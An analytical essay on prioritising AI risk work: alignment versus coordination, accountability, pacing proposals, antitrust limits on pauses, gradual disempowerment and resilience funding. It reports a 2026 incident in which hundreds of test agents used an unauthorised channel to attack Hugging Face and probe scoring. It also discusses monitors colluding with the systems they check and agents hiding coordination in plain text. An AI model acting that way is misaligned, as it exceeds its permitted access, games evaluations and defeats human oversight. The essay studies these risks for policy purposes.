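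These studies use different meanings of "aligned", and none shows that its agents were perfectly aligned at the start. They therefore can't show whether (a) or (c) is correct, because a defender of (a) can attribute the group's behaviour to flaws its members already had. On either view, developers need to test groups of agents as well as individual agents. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that coordination "doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence nor alignment at the individual level".

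### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved a much larger group and was not part of an experiment on cooperation. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents nevertheless exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR believes the agents' main aim was to understand how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

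A defender of (a) can point to the agent that recognised the attack as outside its intended scope and continued anyway. METR called the event a misalignment incident. An aligned agent would have stopped regardless of what the others were doing, and if all 1,200 agents had been aligned, there would have been no attack.

But the same agent cited its peers' participation as one of its reasons, so it might have stopped if it had been alone. About 500 agents did not join, which suggests that the task alone didn't make an attack inevitable. On this reading, the agents had a weakness that some of them might never have shown on their own, and contact between them turned it into a joint operation.

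The two readings are compatible, and running the same agents on the same task without contact between them would show how much each explains. If 5 per cent attacked when alone, 60 of 1,200 isolated agents would attack, and contact would account for the other 640 attackers. If 55 per cent attacked when alone, isolation would have stopped only about 40. Alignment researchers could train agents to disregard misconduct by their peers, and security engineers could close unauthorised channels. Either measure might have stopped most of the attack, so the incident doesn't show which line of work deserves more money.

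Large groups of capable agents are already working together, and nobody has yet solved single-single alignment, which counts against the timing premise of the deferral argument. Testing agents individually or even in pairs won't be enough, since 1,200 agents form more than 719,000 pairs. Critch calculated that to be just 55 per cent sure that none of a million operations ends in disaster, one has to be about 99.99994 per cent sure of each. His calculation treats the operations as independent, but agents that copy one another may all fail at once. Limiting how many agents can communicate and what they can do together would reduce the damage even if no one can make each agent that reliable.

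### Collusion against people

The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated fairly well, and better cooperation would have made them more dangerous. Collusion, which is cooperation among some parties at the expense of others, uses many of the same skills as beneficial cooperation. Hammond and colleagues list it, along with miscoordination and conflict, among the main risks from groups of AI agents.

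Suppose two shops let AI agents set their prices. While the agents compete, both shops charge £10 for an item that costs them £8. If the agents learn to cooperate, they can both charge £14 and triple the profit on each sale. Each agent serves its own shop faithfully, but customers pay £4 more. Critch fears a more extreme result, in which machines cooperate better and faster with one another than with people, gradually exclude people from decisions, and perhaps replace them entirely. He sees this danger even in the kind of multi-agent research he considers most useful.

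Agents may also collude against their principals. Many safety plans rely on one AI system to check another. If two independent monitors each miss one violation in ten, together they miss one in a hundred. If the second has learned to copy the first one's verdict, they miss one in ten, and if both cooperate with the system they are supposed to check, they may miss every violation. Reading the agents' messages may not reveal collusion, because Motwani and colleagues (2024), cited by Großmann, report that agents can hide their coordination in ordinary-looking text.

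A funder should therefore ask who could use a new method of cooperation, and against whom. A method that lets agents make binding agreements in private would help the two shops as much as it helps two states trying to avoid a war. The shops would gain much less from a method that works only when principals and outside inspectors can read the agreement, because the customers' representatives would soon find out about the price. But human review takes time, and a company whose agents wait for it may lose business to rivals that skip it. Few companies are likely to adopt the safer method unless their competitors have to use it too.

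## Governance and societal resilience under each answer

A company can let people review its agents' agreements without losing ground to competitors if a rule makes them do the same. Governance is needed to make such rules under all three answers. Under (a) the rules have to hold developers to alignment standards, under (b) make firms and states answer to those they serve, and under (c) change what competition rewards. The measures needed for societal resilience depend less on the answer, because a hospital without power needs a generator whatever caused the failure.

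### Three kinds of governance

If (a) is right, governance is useful mainly for getting aligned systems into use, for example through mandatory testing. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted the US government to require tests for risks from cyberattacks, biology, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

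Governance can also give alignment researchers more time. By METR's measurements, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. Suppose systems become dangerous once they can complete tasks 16 times as long as today's, which is four doublings away. Those doublings would take 16 months at the current rate, or 32 months if a limit on progress slowed each one to eight months. Under (a), the extra 16 months are useful only if researchers use them to make alignment better or cheaper.

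If (b) is right, aligned software is not enough, because a board could still use it to deceive shareholders, or a minister to deceive voters. Governance then has to give principals ways to watch and replace their agents, such as audits, elections, courts, and rules against ministers taking jobs in industries they have just regulated.

If (c) is right, honest boards and loyal governments can still push one another into disaster, so governance has to change their incentives. Suppose two AI companies each decide whether to slow down or race. Each gets 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing yields 1 more whatever the other company does, so a fine of more than 1 would make slowing down the better choice if every violation were caught. If inspectors miss some violations, the fine has to be larger. With a fine of 5, they would have to catch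 more than one violation in five.

The three kinds of measure differ in what they would change if every agent were already faithful. An audit would find nothing to report, but a fine for racing would still change what the companies do.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development (Fortune, 2026). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), supported the request and stressed that the signatories wanted mechanisms for later use, not a slowdown now. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argued that no company or country can slow the pace alone.

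The two companies in the example are in the same position, so the request belongs mainly under (c). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also makes the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma. But someone who accepts (a) could have signed too, because competition between companies that serve their owners well may lead one of them to release a misaligned system.

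In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower progress now. The Indian Express describes his plan in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

- Embedded evaluators from outside the company would have the kind of access that employees have. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished product.
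- AI companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei's stated purpose fits (a) best, though his means fit all three answers. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities, if spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. He also wants to keep advanced chips from China, so that a slowdown doesn't let it overtake the United States. That would protect the lead that allows the United States to slow down, but it could also make China less willing to join an agreement.

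Anthropic adopted embedded evaluators on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them might delay the replacement of workers, but it would not address automated research inside the companies, the subject of the July letter.

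On 29 September, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). These measures address (b), because an auditor and a committee make it harder for executives to hide problems from their board. They do not change the incentive to race. A fully informed board may still decide to race because its shareholders would lose if the company stopped alone.

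| Proposal | Standards and time, for (a) | Accountability, for (b) | Changed incentives, for (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July letter | Time, if governments use the tools | None | Tools for a later agreement |
| Embedded evaluators | Checks on training and models | Outsiders learn of incidents | Verification only |
| Agreement among companies in democracies | Common standards and time | None | Limits on the pace |
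| Coordination with authoritarian governments | Time | None | Possible treaty |
| White House accord | Internal controls | Auditor and board committee | None |

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's company is winning that race and preparing to go public. His objection is in the spirit of (b), because even a sincere chief executive answers to investors, and the people his decisions put at risk can't dismiss him.

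Legislation would meet part of that objection, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for it. Amodei also tries to change incentives without legislation by asking new recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He finds that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this method but thinks that Anthropic's standards are far too low and that its race towards superintelligence draws others in. Recruits can reward a practice that costs a company little, but they are unlikely to make up for the loss if the company stops building its most profitable product.

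### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Amodei concedes that some coordination between companies is "legally challenging". Felstead (2026) explains why in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they hold a few kinds of agreement illegal without considering any justification. An agreement between competitors to limit output is a standard example, and a joint pause is in form an agreement to stop developing and selling products.

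The legal risk of coordinated pausing depends on the scheme's design. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes four versions of a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause if a model fails.

1. Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. Felstead sees little legal risk here, because nobody has agreed to anything.
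2. Developers agree to pause together under certain conditions. This is the riskiest version, since a court might condemn it without considering safety.
3. Each developer signs a contract with the same auditor, who tests all the models and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still restricts another company's output.
4. The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause. The antitrust problem then largely disappears, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

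A voluntary pause with no enforcement carries the least legal risk, but it is also the least likely to work. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all AI laboratories to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. An effective pause needs commitments, inspections and penalties, which would also prove to a court that the companies had made an agreement. Anthropic has stated that it expects it would slow down or pause if its main competitors verifiably did the same. It risks little by making this statement while the law discourages the companies from arranging such a pause.

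Safety might not succeed as a defence in an antitrust case. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient when the risk is a catastrophe caused by AI. But even a company that expected to win would face years of litigation, possible triple damages, and lawsuits from state attorneys general, whom a friendly federal government can't restrain.

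The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead wants the new guidance to cover safety. He doesn't want a general exemption, because companies could use it to hide ordinary collusion. That caution makes most sense to someone who accepts (b), since companies that meet to discuss safety thresholds could also agree to divide up customers. A statute that fixed the thresholds would make such meetings unnecessary, though Felstead thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon. It would also bind only companies under American jurisdiction, so a worldwide slowdown would still need the kind of agreement between great powers that Carl Shulman considered achievable.

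### Gradual disempowerment

An agreement to slow down assumes that people will still be in charge when it ends. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any sudden leap in AI capabilities or any plot by AI systems. This is the strongest case for (c), because the argument can apply even when AI systems do what their owners want. The paper also calls an economy or a state "aligned" if it gives people what they want, whereas (a) concerns only the alignment of AI systems.

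People influence the economy and the state deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people may have more influence because societies need them. Societies have always run on human labour and thought, so those in charge have had to keep people alive, fairly healthy and willing to cooperate. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

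In the economy, the dependence works through wages. Labour receives about 60 per cent of American output, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of it. Most people earn their money by doing work that companies need, and companies make what those people want because they can pay for it. If AI does the work more cheaply, the money goes elsewhere and companies produce for whoever receives it.

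This could happen while people get richer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and people receive 60. It then grows a hundredfold, while their share falls to 3 per cent. They now receive 300 units, five times as much as before, but 97 per cent of the economy serves other purposes. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if people can no longer afford necessities, for instance if automated firms outbid them for land and energy. If land prices also rose twentyfold in this example, people's income would buy only a quarter as much land as before.

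States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments have historically had a reason to build schools and extend political rights because they needed educated workers and motivated armies. Rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue, need their people less, so they can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army and give less attention to everyone else. AI could give any government a similar source of revenue. It could also replace the police and soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

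Culture depends on people too. An idea that ruins the communities that adopt it tends to disappear with them, which has limited how harmful ideas can become. This limit weakens if AI systems can create and spread ideas themselves. AI may also change what people want. Großmann uses the term "performative target shift" for a system altering the values by which people judge it. For example, widespread use of AI may make people more willing to let it act on its own. An assistant could help form its user's wishes and then satisfy all of them.

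Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy part of society may not correct the others, because influence can run in either direction. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits to shape both laws and public attitudes. A correction can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes automated firms and pays everyone an income, it solves the problem of lost wages but shifts economic power from citizens to the state, because citizens who used to fund the state now depend on it.

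### How far the argument supports (c)

The economic part fits (c) well. Firms that replace their staff with cheaper, obedient AI don't fail any principal, but most people lose the income that gave other firms a reason to serve them, as in the early part of Critch's story.

The part about states is weaker support, because citizens do delegate to their government. A government that neglects them once it no longer needs their taxes is therefore failing its principals. A defender of (b) can accept everything Kulveit and colleagues write about this and take it to explain why such failures will become more common.

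States would be an example of (c) only if a government stayed loyal to its citizens and still took power away from them. Competition between states could cause this. Suppose a country keeps human officers in its chain of command because they can refuse unlawful orders, while a rival's automated forces react a hundred times faster. A loyal government might automate its own forces to protect its citizens from conquest, and its rival might have automated for the same reason. Both populations would have lost a safeguard they would have preferred to keep.

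*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises the objection that it makes sense to leave most of the work until later, which is more about timing than about which answer is right. Because disempowerment is a slow process, people will understand it much better once it is under way, and they will have powerful AI to help them respond. If everyone stood to lose all their power, everyone would also have a very strong reason to prevent it.

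The objection succeeds if people notice the problem while they can still do something about it. Falling wages would be a clear warning, but they might come late. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse only as full automation approaches. By then, governments might already have automated much of their administration and police. People could therefore lose influence while their living standards improved.

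The argument is also less complete about how disempowerment leads to extinction. One commenter on a later post asked why companies would do things that are catastrophic for their own shareholders, and Paul Christiano asked Critch a similar question about the production web. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Millidge, who argues that owning capital doesn't secure power when technology changes quickly. English landowners had most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost influence to entrepreneurs. But they lost relative power and did not starve, so the example supports relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment.

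### Whether a loyal AI for everyone would be enough

Single-single alignment might stop the process if everyone had a capable AI system working for them. In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) thinks that an aligned and competitive AI representative for each person would resolve most of the problem if it came early enough. The representative could invest its user's savings as skilfully as anyone else's are invested, and could warn its user when shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were losing control of a democracy. The "intelligence curse" is the related worry that the powerful will stop investing in people whose labour has no value.

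Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, agrees that representatives would help but doubts that they would be enough, because companies and states would have AI systems too. In his illustrative example, individuals now hold 60 per cent of the world's ability to pursue goals, and companies and states hold 20 per cent each. If AI makes individuals three times as effective and companies and states ten times as effective, individuals' share falls to about 31 per cent (180 out of 580), although each of them can do much more than before.

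Companies already hire better lawyers than most people can afford. Kulveit thinks AI would make the imbalance worse, because companies today rely on human brains for their reasoning, and one clever person can still outwit them. A cheap assistant would probably lose to a system that a company had spent a fortune on. Many copies working for one company could also share information and plans easily, while the assistants of a million people with different aims would struggle to act together. Some commenters were more hopeful on this point and expected AI representatives to coordinate much better than human negotiators do.

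Another commenter argued that while AI systems are still weak, what people get from them depends on their skill and free time, which favours the legal departments of governments and corporations over a tired warehouse worker. In the commenter's view, once the systems are strong enough for skill not to matter, they can also do the worker's job, which leaves the worker with nothing to bargain with, however good the AI's advice is.

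Even weak assistants could be useful before that point, because people will still have votes, wages and savings. Greenblatt himself wants people to negotiate while they have power. The dilemma is also less severe if the powerful disagree. Another commenter noted that companies, parties and agencies compete with one another, and that some would gain by siding with ordinary people.

Kulveit concludes that people would still need something like a state whose purpose is to keep its citizens powerful. Under one proposal in the comments, the government would give every citizen an equally powerful AI representative, and these AIs would debate under fixed rules in a kind of parliament. This would remove the advantage of wealth inside the parliament, but somebody would still have to stop companies and rich people from using stronger AIs outside it. Giving everyone a loyal AI would therefore reduce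 the risk most if governance limited the differences in power between AIs. The reducible share, r, would depend partly on work that isn't alignment research.

### Research projects and Greenblatt's alternatives

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. In May 2025, one of those colleagues, Douglas, published *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, a list of work that might lead to such a plan. Douglas expected that a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of the projects in 10 to 20 hours.

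- **Indicators.** Researchers would look for ways to measure and forecast human influence. The 2025 paper suggests the share of output that goes to AI, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws as a sign of whether people can still understand them.
- **Historical study.** Cases include the Meiji Restoration in Japan, the East India Company's rule in India, the largely peaceful decline of the British aristocracy, and Norway, which has oil wealth but did not become a rentier state. Douglas also wants to know how the printing press and recommendation algorithms changed the balance of power.
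- **Simulation.** Experiments with hundreds of AI agents could show how ideas spread among them, and whether groups can escape from a stable situation that is bad for all of them.
- **Policy levers.** Douglas thinks that red tape is almost certain to fail in the long run but is crucial in the short run, so researchers should find out which barriers are both useful and feasible.

He also wants people to study how remedies for different AI risks interact. For example, he guesses that putting all advanced AI development into one national laboratory would reduce racing and so the risk of misalignment. But it might also make a coup easier and weaken citizens relative to the state. A funder who accepts (a) might welcome such a laboratory, while one who accepts (b) would have good reason to fear it.

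Douglas wants developers to build AI that complements people instead of replacing them. Greenblatt replied that he didn't understand why this would help, since full automation would soon follow anyway. Douglas answered that the period in which people with AI outperform AI alone is worth extending because it is particularly valuable for doing useful work. Greenblatt doubted that it would last much longer. Making AI more capable in general is probably the best way to make it more helpful to people, but this also speeds up their replacement. Neither Douglas nor Greenblatt had measured the effect. By Greenblatt's reasoning, a funder should at least avoid paying for tools that companies already want to sell.

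Greenblatt's own list, which took him about an hour and a half, has three main items. Two of them are the aligned representative and mandatory interoperability. Interoperability would require AI companies to let outside firms retrain their models for customers, much as some telephone companies have to let competitors use their lines. Customers could then choose a firm they trusted to align their assistant, without the dangers of publishing the model. The outside firms would still need safeguards against misuse, such as help with biological weapons. One commenter objected that AI companies would keep their profits and their access to more advanced systems than the public has. Another thought that competition among the outside firms might at least push prices down.

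The remaining item is public awareness, which companies could raise through transparency and demonstrations of what AI can do. Greenblatt also wants companies to release models more often, which would narrow the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI that companies use internally. Withholding new capabilities, as Musk suggests, would widen that gap. Slower release may therefore allow more time to prepare for a dangerous system but weaken the people whom gradual disempowerment threatens.

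Greenblatt gives lower priority to redistribution, defending democracy and open-source AI. He would leave the theory of how to align a whole civilisation to aligned AI advisers, and Douglas also guesses that it may have to wait for them. Of all these projects, measuring indicators suffers most from delay, because even a cleverer researcher can't later go back and survey how many company decisions people made in 2026.

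The two also disagree about the stakes. Greenblatt doubts that these processes would kill huge numbers of people or disempower everyone, although he thinks a small group could well gain far too much power. He considers misaligned AI more dangerous and works on that. His list is advice for people who do not share this view.

### What resilience work consists of

Resilience work assumes that even very effective safeguards will let some dangerous failures through. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention, such as testing models and restricting their use. Plans for responding to incidents are much less developed, especially for coordination during a crisis.

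Other fields have had longer to prepare and have developed methods of coordination. The International Atomic Energy Agency provides standard categories for nuclear incidents, so people already share the same terms when an emergency happens. International health rules require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. In the United States, designated agencies bring together the operators of each kind of critical infrastructure.

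AI incidents are harder to classify. Mengesha mentions a cyberattack that disables the safety systems of a biological laboratory, and a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself. It isn't obvious who would take charge in either case. He proposes a public registry of such scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Participants might also have to deposit money, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

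An AI company might plan to switch off a model that was attacking power stations, while a hospital planned to rely on the same model to schedule its emergency staff. Each plan looks sensible alone, and a registry of such plans could reveal the conflict before a crisis. But a plan to stop training whenever a competitor's model fails a test would resemble the kinds of agreement that worry antitrust lawyers, so the registry might need legal protection.

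### Why too few people pay for it

Mengesha argues that resilience is underfunded because its benefits are spread widely while its costs fall on a few. In a hypothetical example, an AI company could spend £10 million a year on an emergency team that would prevent £40 million in expected losses. If only £4 million of those losses would fall on the company, paying for the team would leave it £6 million worse off, although society as a whole would gain £30 million. The company also gives up flexibility if it says in advance when it will shut a system down.

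Uncertainty makes cooperation even harder. Mengesha points to experiments in which people had to contribute enough to a common fund to avoid a disaster. When they were unsure how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even though they preferred the cooperative outcome. AI companies don't know how much preparation is enough either, or whether their competitors will contribute.

The company without an emergency team may be serving its shareholders well, so the shortage is a small example of (c). The shortage need not be a catastrophe, and a government that serves its citizens could pay for the team. The argument also applies to alignment, since much of the benefit of a safe model goes to people who never bought it. But customers pay for assistants that follow instructions, and few will pay extra for a national emergency exercise, so resilience is more likely than alignment to lack private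 funding.

Mengesha still thinks prevention deserves the larger investment where human survival is at stake, because there may be no recovery from such a catastrophe. But he argues that a first set of emergency plans may achieve more than one more test when hundreds already exist. Researchers have begun to treat resilience as a field in its own right, and the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 international statement of research priorities, includes it.

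### Which measures depend on the answer

Emergency plans, backups, quick software repairs, the ability to withdraw a faulty model and staff who can run essential services by hand are useful under all three answers, because they help after the damage has begun. A city that loses its water supply needs much the same help whether the cause was a misaligned system, a dishonest operator or a race between honest ones.

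Other measures protect people's influence, and their value varies more.

| Measure | If (a) is right | If (b) is right | If (c) is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency plans, backups and manual operation | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| Soldiers and officials who can refuse orders | Useful until systems are aligned | Useful | Useful, if rival states keep them too |
| Wage insurance and capital accounts | Help with hardship | Help with hardship and give citizens some independence | Help preserve people's influence |
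| Limits on AI in jobs that it does better | Little protection for their cost | Little protection for their cost | Useful, if competitors accept them too |

Amodei's June proposals included wage insurance, capital accounts, tax incentives and a larger safety net. People who lose their jobs need such help under any answer. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also treats meeting people's economic needs as one of the main ways to manage a gradual loss of control. The form of the help matters because a monthly payment leaves the recipient dependent on the government that Kulveit and colleagues worry about, whereas a capital account could give its owner an income that the government would find harder to stop.

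Only (c) gives a strong reason to keep people in work that aligned AI would do better. Under (a), aligned systems would prevent a structural catastrophe anyway. Under (b), making governments accountable and letting them share out the gains would be cheaper than keeping people in that work. Under (c), even a government loyal to its citizens may be unable to keep sharing the gains if its rivals spend everything on growth, so citizens may need bargaining power of their own.

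But a job gives someone bargaining power only if others need that person's cooperation. If a company employs someone only because of a subsidy, it loses nothing when that person goes on strike. A judge whose signature the law requires, or a soldier without whom a weapon can't fire, has influence even when a machine could do the work faster. Reserving such positions for people is therefore a better way to preserve their influence than subsidising employment in general.

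Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more profit a limit costs, the harder companies will try to evade it, and a country that adopts limits alone may fall behind countries whose citizens have less influence. Someone who wants such limits because of (c) should therefore treat them as part of an international agreement, whereas a resilience measure such as a backup generator works even if no other country adopts it.

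## Calculating priorities from the same risk estimate

A treaty on military AI and a set of backup generators may both be worth paying for, but a funder who can afford only one needs to compare their marginal values, meaning how much each would reduce the risk. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, explains how Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, makes such comparisons in its work on global health. The organisation moves money to the area where the next dollar would do more good, and aims to stop when the next dollar would do equally well in either area.

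### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Funders often estimate marginal value from importance, tractability and neglectedness. Oehlsen regards these factors as proxies to use when a direct estimate is too difficult or error-prone. The EA Forum's *ITN framework* gives the formal version that the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt developed in 2014, in which each factor is a ratio.

- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
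- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra pound spent

Multiplying the three cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra pound.

Suppose, with invented figures, that alignment research receives £200 million a year, and that each 1 per cent of extra money removes 0.1 per cent of the risk that alignment research can reduce. A grant of £100 million increases the budget by 50 per cent, so it removes 5 per cent of that risk. Research and policy work on coordination receives £100 million a year, and each 1 per cent of extra money removes 0.08 per cent of the risk that this work can reduce. The same grant doubles that budget and removes 8 per cent. Coordination is the less tractable problem here, but the grant solves a larger part of it because the field is smaller.

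These percentages don't yet measure importance, which depends on how much risk each line of work can address. People who disagree about the reducible share, r, disagree about how much structural risk each line of work can address.

### Two funders who agree on the risk

All figures in this example are invented. Nadia and Tom each have £100 million to give. Both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 per cent. They attribute 8 of those percentage points to a direct takeover by misaligned AI and 12 to structural risk, with no overlap.

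Each can fund one of the two programmes just described. The alignment programme removes 5 per cent of the risk it can act on, which consists of the direct risk and the reducible share of the structural risk. The coordination programme, which combines cooperative AI with governance that changes what competition rewards, removes 8 per cent of the rest. In percentage points, the gains are

alignment: 0.05 × (8 + 12r)

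coordination: 0.08 × 12(1 − r)

Nadia thinks answer (a) is nearly right and puts r at 0.9, so for her alignment gains 0.94 points and coordination 0.10. Tom leans towards (c) and puts r at 0.2, so for him alignment gains 0.52 and coordination 0.77. Nadia should fund alignment and Tom should fund coordination, even though they agree on the size of the risk, how it divides, and what fraction of its target each programme would remove. The gains are equal when r is about 0.36.

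The value of coordination depends on r far more than the value of alignment does. Moving from Nadia's estimate to Tom's cuts the risk that alignment can act on by a little less than half, from 18.8 points to 10.4, and increases the risk left for coordination eightfold, from 1.2 points to 9.6. Even if r were 0, alignment would still reduce the risk of a direct takeover by 0.40 points.

The two would still disagree if both were convinced that the risk is larger or smaller. If the total were 10 per cent, divided in the same proportions, every gain would halve and each would keep the same ranking of the programmes. The total matters more for deciding how much to spend on AI risk overall.

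Yet even that decision depends on more than the size of the risk, as a model by the Stanford economist Charles Jones makes clear. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that the risk falls with total spending x according to

risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the fraction of it that spending can eliminate, and α measures how effective the spending is. More money brings the risk closer to (1 − φ)δ₀ but never below it. In Jones's main case, the risk is 1 per cent over ten years and spending could eliminate half of it. Society should then spend 15.8 per cent of its output each year on reducing the risk. If the initial risk is 0.5 per cent, the recommended share falls to 8.3 per cent.

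In Jones's formula for the best level of spending, δ₀ and φ appear only as a product. Someone who accepts the 1 per cent risk but thinks that spending can eliminate only a quarter of it would therefore also arrive at 8.3 per cent. So people can agree on the risk and differ by a factor of almost two on the right budget. Jones does not claim to know φ, and his simulations draw it at random from the whole range between 0 and 1. Because φ covers every kind of remedy, a funder can't use the model to decide how to divide the money between alignment and coordination.

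### How secure the two rankings are

Nadia's ranking is much more secure than Tom's. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* scores the three factors so that two extra points mean ten times the value. On that scale, alignment leads by about two points for Nadia, while coordination leads by only a third of a point for Tom. His ranking would reverse if the alignment programme removed 7.5 per cent of its risk instead of 5.

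Tom's preference rests on a ratio of about 1.5, and nobody knows the tractability of either field that precisely. 80,000 Hours' scores allow for a tractability range of four orders of magnitude. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* narrows the usual range to two or three, which is still at least a hundredfold difference.

A researcher with Tom's beliefs should probably give more weight to personal fit. According to 80,000 Hours, the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the median impact. Someone who would be twice as productive in alignment as in coordination should choose alignment at r = 0.2, since 2 × 0.52 is more than 0.77. A funder can hire people suited to either field and so has less reason to consider fit.

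### Why r does not decide alone

The two formulas assume that coordination does not lower the risk in the reducible share. The production web is a counterexample, because either alignment or coordination could prevent it.

If coordination worked at full strength on all structural risk, it would gain 0.08 × 12 = 0.96 points whatever the value of r. That is slightly more than Nadia's 0.94 for alignment, so she could be almost sure of (a) and still have a reason to fund coordination. More cautiously, we could assume that coordination works at half strength on the reducible share, perhaps because a slowdown only helps if alignment researchers use the time well. At r = 0.9, coordination then gains 0.53 points, which is less than alignment gains.

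But alignment may also receive more funding than the example assumes. If it already received £600 million a year instead of £200 million, Nadia's £100 million would increase the total by 17 per cent instead of 50, and the gain would fall by two thirds, to 0.31. With both changes, she should fund coordination even if her estimate of r stays the same.

Tom's choice can also reverse. Suppose, as in the argument for deferral, that aligned AI systems could later do half the coordination work just as well and in time. Only the other half would then be worth funding now, and it would gain 0.38 points, less than the 0.52 from alignment.

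| Assumptions | r | Alignment | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two basic formulas | 0.9 | **0.94** | 0.10 |
| Coordination also works at half strength on the reducible share | 0.9 | **0.94** | 0.53 |
| The same, and the alignment field is three times as large | 0.9 | 0.31 | **0.53** |
| The two basic formulas | 0.2 | 0.52 | **0.77** |
| Aligned AI can do half the coordination work later | 0.2 | **0.52** | 0.38 |

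Bold type marks the larger gain in each row. People who argue about whether structural risk reduces to alignment may therefore disagree about crowding or timing instead, and they can find out by each filling in such a table. If they differ only on how much money alignment already receives, further debate about the production web won't resolve their disagreement.

### When the failing agents are people

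Someone who accepts (b) can easily set r too high. Suppose Nadia puts r at 0.9 because she thinks nine tenths of structural risk involves an agent that fails its principal. She still has to ask which of these agents are AI systems. Better AI alignment won't make a minister loyal to the voters, so his failures don't count towards r.

Nadia might conclude that alignment can address 0.5 of structural risk and that another 0.4 comes from failures by boards, firms and governments that only institutional accountability can address. She leaves the last 0.1 for harm that occurs without any agent failing, in case (b) is wrong. The correct value of r is then 0.5, so the alignment programme gains 0.05 × (8 + 12 × 0.5) = 0.70 points instead of 0.94.

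Reducing the 0.4 share of the risk requires an accountability programme, which might pay for independent auditors or for lawyers who help shareholders and citizens enforce their rights. If this programme also removes 8 per cent of the risk it acts on, it gains 0.08 × 12 × 0.4 = 0.38 points. Coordination between faithful agents gains only 0.10 points, because it acts on the remaining tenth of the risk. The basic formula would have assigned coordination all the risk that alignment can't reduce and given it 0.48 points, five times too much.

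Alignment remains the best choice in this version as long as it reaches more than about 0.30 of structural risk. If alignment reached only 0.2 and accountability reached 0.7, the gain from alignment would be 0.52 and the gain from accountability 0.67. Tom also puts r at 0.2, but he would spend his money on agreements between rivals. Two funders can therefore agree on the risk estimate and the value of r but choose different programmes, because one accepts (b) and the other (c).

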